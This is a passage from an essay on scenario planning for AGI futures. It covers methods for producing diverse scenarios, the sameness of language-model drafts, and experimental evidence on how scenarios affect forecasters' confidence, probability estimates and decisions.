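The organisers had left some details of the attackers' scenario open. Groups spent time arguing about what to focus on, but Batalis and colleagues write that the most valuable and novel insights came from these open-ended discussions. This was their impression of one pilot, and no group worked from a more detailed version for comparison. Batalis and colleagues also found that clear roles and constraints cut down on unproductive "what if" debates. A sensible compromise for AGI exercises would be to specify who the players are and what they must decide, but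 let them work out how the world got there.

### Open calls, long lists and four archetypes

Writing workshops ask each participant for a complete scenario. In 2021 the research group AI Impacts held one where people wrote short "vignettes" of how AI might develop and commented on one another's. The workshop was meant to produce many futures, but it is best known for one, *What 2026 Looks Like* by Kokotajlo, who went on to write *AI 2027*. Organisers who want variety probably need to edit the less polished vignettes and publish them all as a set.

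A list can name far more futures than a workshop can develop. "60+ Possible Futures", posted on LessWrong in 2023, briefly describes each outcome, including some in which nobody builds AGI. The entries are too short to explain who does what or why, but they make a good checklist. A team can mark the futures its own scenarios cover and ask why it skipped the rest.

Contests can direct effort towards a neglected area. In its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute asked for hopeful accounts of 2045, in a world where AGI had existed for at least five years. Entrants had to supply a timeline as well as stories, which made them think about how to reach a good outcome. The rules excluded major wars and other global catastrophes, so entrants did not have to address some of the hardest parts of the transition.

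Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, offers a quicker prompt. He concluded that the many images people have of the future fall into four broad types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In workshops based on his work, each group receives one type and has to take it seriously, whether or not its members find it likely. Applied to AGI, the types might suggest:

| Type | Published example | A version few people have written |
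|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The OECD's "Progress Continues" | AI becomes as dull as electricity, and politics moves on to other subjects |
| Collapse | The race ending of *AI 2027* | A major AI provider fails, and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand |
| Discipline | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Several countries limit AI that they consider safe, to protect religious life or skilled work |
| Transformation | *The Age of Em* | Family and property law change to include AI companions, without any superintelligence |

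By this test, the OECD's four main scenarios mostly describe growth at different speeds, and none is chiefly about collapse or discipline. The categories are loose, though. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits both collapse and transformation, because people's world collapses while nearly everything else is transformed. A set of scenarios could also cover all four types and still include a race between the United States and China in every one.

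### Scenarios from language models

Language models can write a scenario cheaply in minutes, and they can also play games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in a CIA journal, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against characters controlled by language models. A team could run far more of these games than any human group has time to play.

Generating more drafts with language models may not add variety. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories from ten language models with stories that people had written for an online forum. Using human judges and three automatic methods to measure narrative similarity, they found that the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models converged on a sort of average story, which resembled individual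 human stories but lacked the range of a group of human authors. Telling the models what to avoid made little difference, and neither did raising the "temperature", a setting that makes their choice of words more random. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that answers to open-ended questions were also alike, both when one model answered repeatedly and across different models.

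Results from short stories may not carry over to foresight scenarios, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on AGI futures. Researchers could give the same brief to several models and several human groups, then have judges score every draft on the same dimensions without knowing who wrote it. The researchers could then compare the distances between drafts and count the coherent futures that are missing from published sets. The models might do worse here than on fiction, because their training data probably includes a lot of commentary on a few famous AGI scenarios.

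Generating more drafts helps, but only if the model occasionally writes unusual futures. Suppose one draft in a hundred describes a particular neglected future. Twenty independent drafts have an 82 per cent chance of missing it (0.99²⁰), but 200 drafts have only a 13 per cent chance. Somebody then has to find it among the 200.

Assigning the content in advance is more promising than asking for something different:

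1. Choose the dimensions and have a computer draw combinations of values, including some that published scenarios neglect.
2. Give the model one combination at a time, and ask how the world got there, with actors and dates.
3. Have a reader who hasn't seen the assignment score each draft on the same dimensions.
4. Rewrite any draft whose scores don't match, since it has probably slipped back towards a familiar story.
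5. List what the remaining drafts have in common, and turn each shared feature into a new dimension.

The fifth step uses similarities between the models' drafts to find assumptions the team can reverse. For example, 18 of 20 drafts might put an American company at the centre, although nobody asked for one. The team can then apply the rules for selecting diverse sets to narrow the drafts to a handful. This procedure guarantees variety only on the dimensions in the assignment, and how well it works for AGI scenarios is still an open question.

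### Who takes part

The players in these exercises tend to know a lot about AI or government. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that, over the years, new players already knew more about AI risk. This probably made the games run more smoothly, but perhaps also made them less surprising.

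Expertise in one area doesn't carry over to every role. The same facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Players without experience of China would presumably find it harder still to play a Chinese leader. The facilitators report that China was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk in their games, but this may reflect who played China as much as how Beijing would act.

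Outsiders can correct experts on how institutions work. In the disease-detection workshop, policy specialists pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the group changed the proposal. But discussions sometimes wandered or stayed vague because participants lacked shared background, so Batalis and colleagues suggest an introductory session. For AGI, that session should cover what current systems can do and leave out the well-known scenarios, which could anchor people before they form their own ideas.

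Outsiders will still get things wrong. A nurse might assume that a medical AI learns permanently from every patient it talks to, while an engineer might assume that a hospital can replace a faulty system overnight. Either mistake could lead to a useful scenario if someone asks what would have to change to make it true. Organisers can therefore collect ideas from each person before the group meets, and let specialists reject only what is impossible, with a written reason. They should also let outsiders propose the dimensions along which scenarios vary, because a trade unionist who can only choose between fast and slow AI progress cannot say that her members care more about who sets their shifts.

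## Does considering more futures improve judgement?

A wide set of futures takes months to build, and the effort is worthwhile only if the people who use it then make better judgements. Firms adopted scenario planning long before researchers tested whether it had this effect. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, said they used it. The paper's literature search found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, and the participants in all three were students. A separate field study had linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning.

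### Effects on confidence

People tend to be too sure of their estimates. When they give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the answer typically falls inside it only about half the time (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). Anything that makes people widen their ranges should therefore usually help.

Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) describes two experiments on whether scenarios have this effect. Business students forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue they had chosen, such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. The experiments had no control group, so some of the widening could have come from thinking about the same question twice. Two further experiments tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other. Schoemaker concluded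 that scenarios work because a detailed story makes an unlikely outcome feel more likely than it should, which offsets people's tendency to ignore such outcomes.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and they did have a control group. In their study, 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

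The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result is about how confident people said they were. They measured uncertainty separately, and the number and type of scenarios did affect it. After thinking about a central forecast, someone can feel surer of it and still accept that the outcome could be far from it. A planner should care more about the range, since it determines what the plan has to withstand.

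Reading two opposing scenarios can also distort judgement. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a second scenario with the opposite outlook made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. Similarly, a reader who goes straight from an AI utopia to an AI catastrophe might find the utopia rosier than they would have if they had read it alone. This is a reason to include intermediate futures, though the study did not test whether that helps.

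### Effects on decisions

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when only the description of the facts changes, for example from jobs lost to jobs saved. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional strategy tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished an interesting exercise may well think they decided better even if they didn't.

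To get evidence from professionals with real decisions to make, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company owners, transport executives and government planners. In the morning, each expert worked through one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared results. Before the workshop and again during it, the experts said which investments the agency should make and how sure they were.

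At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements between the first questionnaire and the last, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale with a maximum of 1. At a state transport department, experts changed 55 per cent of their judgements, and the overall spread of confidence again stayed much the same. After using the scenarios, the experts were surer of some investments and less sure of others, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

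The results from the port after the morning session are more worrying. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. For investments that the group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent overall. The questionnaire asked what the agency should build regardless of which future arrived. The experts therefore shifted their recommendations towards a scenario that the organisers had assigned them by lot, which is a strong argument against showing anyone only one scenario.

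Experts who were certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the others. Phadnis and colleagues note that this may be partly an artefact, since someone who already fully supports an investment cannot support it more.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several scenarios changes the kind of plan people want. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies:

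| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set aside money for this type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is probably the best evidence that a set of scenarios changes decisions in the direction its supporters hope for, but it is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Participants answered after a day devoted to uncertainty, and the more flexible options were identified in the questionnaire, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. None of the workshops had a control group, and nobody will know for decades whether the flexible choices were better.

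### When the probabilities add up to 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158 per cent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts got worse.

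The experts whose judgement suffered most were the ones who usually forecast best. Tetlock calls them foxes, meaning open-minded people who draw on many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect was stronger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and for stories of change than for stories in which things stay the same. Hedgehogs were largely unaffected because they dismissed the stories. They also dismiss alternative versions of history. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that events it explained had nearly turned out differently.

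Canada and Japan are only two cases, and the more dramatic scenarios did not happen in either. But Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if a few more people had voted for it, the foxes might have looked wise. Their total of 158 per cent would have been wrong whatever the result.

Support theory predicts this error, and judging the whole before the parts corrects it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI progress will stall for at least two years before 2035, and a 70 per cent chance that it won't. She then reads several detailed stories and judges each one separately. All the numbers are invented:

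| Outcome by 2035 | Judged story by story | Whole first, then divided |
|---|---|---|
| Stall, mainly because of technical limits | 20% | 40% of 30% = 12% |
| Stall, mainly because of a financial crash | 20% | 30% of 30% = 9% |
| Stall, mainly because of lost chip supplies | 10% | 20% of 30% = 6% |
| Stall, mainly for another reason | 5% | 10% of 30% = 3% |
| No stall, steady progress | 50% | 60% of 70% = 42% |
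| No stall, faster progress | 35% | 40% of 70% = 28% |
| Total | 140% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, she keeps her original 30 per cent and asks only how a stall would divide among its causes:

*P*(stall from a crash) = *P*(stall) × *P*(crash is the main cause, given a stall) = 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

She might instead divide every number in the middle column by 1.4 so that they add up to 100 per cent, but this would keep part of the error. The four kinds of stall would total 39 per cent instead of 30, although she has learned nothing about AI. According to LeCompte, many foxes did something similar when Tetlock showed them their totals, by moving towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts.

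However, if one of the stories includes a cause of a stall that she had never considered, she has a good reason to raise the 30 per cent. She should do that as a separate step, write down the reason, and lower the chance of no stall by the same amount.

A much larger experiment suggests that thinking about more futures can improve accuracy when people also learn to avoid this trap. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to come up with new futures and consider more possibilities, and to avoid overpredicting change or giving probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened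 and to average several estimates.

In the first year, 85 questions about world events closed, and the researchers scored the forecasts against what happened. Forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did best. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The gain from scenario training is about the same as giving the right answer a 55 per cent chance every time instead of 53. In the middle two weeks of a question, scenario-trained forecasters who worked alone did no better than untrained ones. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year.

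This experiment is better evidence on accuracy than Tetlock's two exercises, because it had random assignment, a control group and many more questions. But the scenario training both encouraged people to imagine more futures and warned them about doing it badly, so the warnings alone may have produced the gain.

### What energy forecasters missed

Few people score old scenario sets, but researchers have scored old energy forecasts. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Most forecasts made from 1950 to 1980 were too high, and the forecasters consistently underestimated their uncertainty. Collecting more forecasts of the same kind would not have helped much, because most of the errors were in the same direction.

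Craig and colleagues put much of the blame on surprises that the models left out. Their main example is the oil embargoes of the 1970s, after which the American economy became much more energy-efficient than forecasters had expected. A simple calculation shows how even a wide range of forecasts can miss the outcome if they all leave out such a change. Suppose energy use starts at 100 and forecasters assume it will rise in step with the economy. If they allow for economic growth of 2 to 4 per cent a year, their forecasts for energy use after 25 years will run from 164 to 267. Now suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the middle of their range, but needs 2 per cent less energy per unit of output each year. Energy use then reaches only about 126, well below the lowest forecast, because the forecasters held efficiency fixed.

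Business forecasts can fail in the same way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose marketing staff expected to sell between 23 and 35 units a day. The company built a highly automated factory for that range. A worldwide recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the factory lost a great deal of money. The staff needed to consider a recession, since a wider range for demand in ordinary times would probably not have prevented the loss.

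A forecast can be useful even if it is wrong. Jonathan Koomey, one of the three researchers, told Berkeley Lab that forecasts are valuable when they show people the consequences of their choices, and that the best forecasters make their hidden assumptions explicit. An energy forecaster who wrote "we assume that efficiency stays the same" would have given readers an assumption to question. AGI scenario writers could do the same with little effort by listing the assumptions that all their scenarios share.

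### The costs of a wider set

The most obvious drawback of considering more scenarios is that each gets less attention. In a three-hour meeting, four scenarios get 45 minutes each, but twelve get only 15. The transport workshops avoided this by having each group study one scenario closely and then report to the others, though the morning's results show that the groups need to meet before anyone makes a recommendation. A team can also keep one set of scenarios for persuading the public and another for stress-testing plans. Otherwise, newspapers can report a stress-test scenario as a prediction.

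Another drawback is that a set of five scenarios gives each one equal space, however likely it is. A reader may come away thinking that a remote possibility is as likely as the future most experts expect. Many teams refuse to attach probabilities, but readers will then supply their own, and Tetlock's results suggest they will do it badly. It seems better to attach rough probabilities once the set is complete, because a team that does it earlier may never write the unlikely futures. People who haven't read the stories could first estimate the probabilities of broad categories, such as a stall or no stall, and the scenario writers could then divide each probability among the scenarios in that category.

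Those estimates should leave some probability for futures that are not on the list. In an experiment that MIT Sloan Management Review cites, hospitality managers gave far too little probability to "all other", much as people did with the car that wouldn't start. A team that gives its five scenarios 40, 25, 15, 7 and 3 per cent has left 10 per cent for everything else, which may be too little. The AI risk researchers who answered the 2020 survey gave 20 per cent to unlisted scenarios, and ranges that should miss the true value one time in ten often miss it half the time. Leaving some probability for unlisted futures also justifies keeping some money and staff uncommitted, since nobody can write a specific plan for a future that isn't on the list.

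Wider sets of scenarios can also delay decisions, because a team can always find another future to consider and may still be analysing them when one starts to happen. Signposts help because they let a government decide in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. For example, a finance ministry could approve money for retraining now and release it automatically if office employment falls by 5 per cent in a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do and that job programmes can respond to observed changes in the labour market, while investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive. A signpost is only useful if someone is responsible for watching it and has the authority to act.

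The hardest problem to prevent is people using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. An official who doesn't want to regulate AI can point to a future in which regulation backfires, and a large enough set of scenarios will always contain one. Even the encouraging result from the federal transport workshop has this weakness. Participants became more flexible by moving away from building specific projects, and in the most flexible option the agency only set money aside. That is sensible if waiting does little harm, but a government can also call its plan flexible when it has only put off choosing. A useful rule is to treat inaction as one of the options and test it against every scenario. It will often do much worse than the best option. Governments can also prepare while the odds are still disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without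 first agreeing how likely it is.

### From students, ports and power stations to AGI

Professionals are probably no better than students at avoiding these errors. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university to estimate ranges for facts about the IT industry and the university, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. In Tetlock's exercises, the experts did worse than the amateurs. Detailed stories will therefore probably inflate the probability estimates of AI researchers and officials too. Knowing a lot about AI may even make the effect worse, since an expert can supply more convincing details.

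Results about how scenarios affect decisions carry over less well to AGI. The transport experts were judging ports and motorways, whose purposes and costs they understood. People who plan for AGI disagree about what it is, and some of their options, such as inspecting another country's data centres, have little or no history. Scenarios might help these planners more because they have less experience to rely on, but might also mislead them more because there is less to check the scenarios against. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts that would show how well its methods work.

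The questions in the forecasting tournament stayed open for about three months on average. Training like that will probably help with questions such as whether a company will release a certain model by spring, but the results are much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2045. The energy record covers decades, but energy forecasters had long data series on a quantity that everyone measured in much the same way. If they still missed a change as large as the one in efficiency, AGI forecasters have probably missed something at least as important.

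None of these experiments used AGI scenarios, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested a published set of AGI scenarios in this way. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (Tetlock and seven co-authors, 2025) examines a related question, what happens when people who disagree about AI risk work together, but it does not test scenario sets.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run, and *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) provides a model. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. An AGI version could randomly give officials one detailed story, four stories that differ mainly in speed, four that differ in many ways, or only a forecast. Each official would then write a plan for the same problem, such as keeping hospitals running if a foreign AI supplier cut off access.

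Judges who didn't know which material an official had seen could test every plan against new futures, written by people who hadn't seen any of the sets. The organisers could also ask officials for probabilities, check whether they add up to 100 per cent, and score some short-range forecasts a year later. If the officials with the more varied stories wrote plans that failed in fewer of the new futures, that would be much better evidence that breadth helps than wider ranges or satisfied participants. The test would probably need a few hundred officials and a year, which is less than many teams put into writing a single set.
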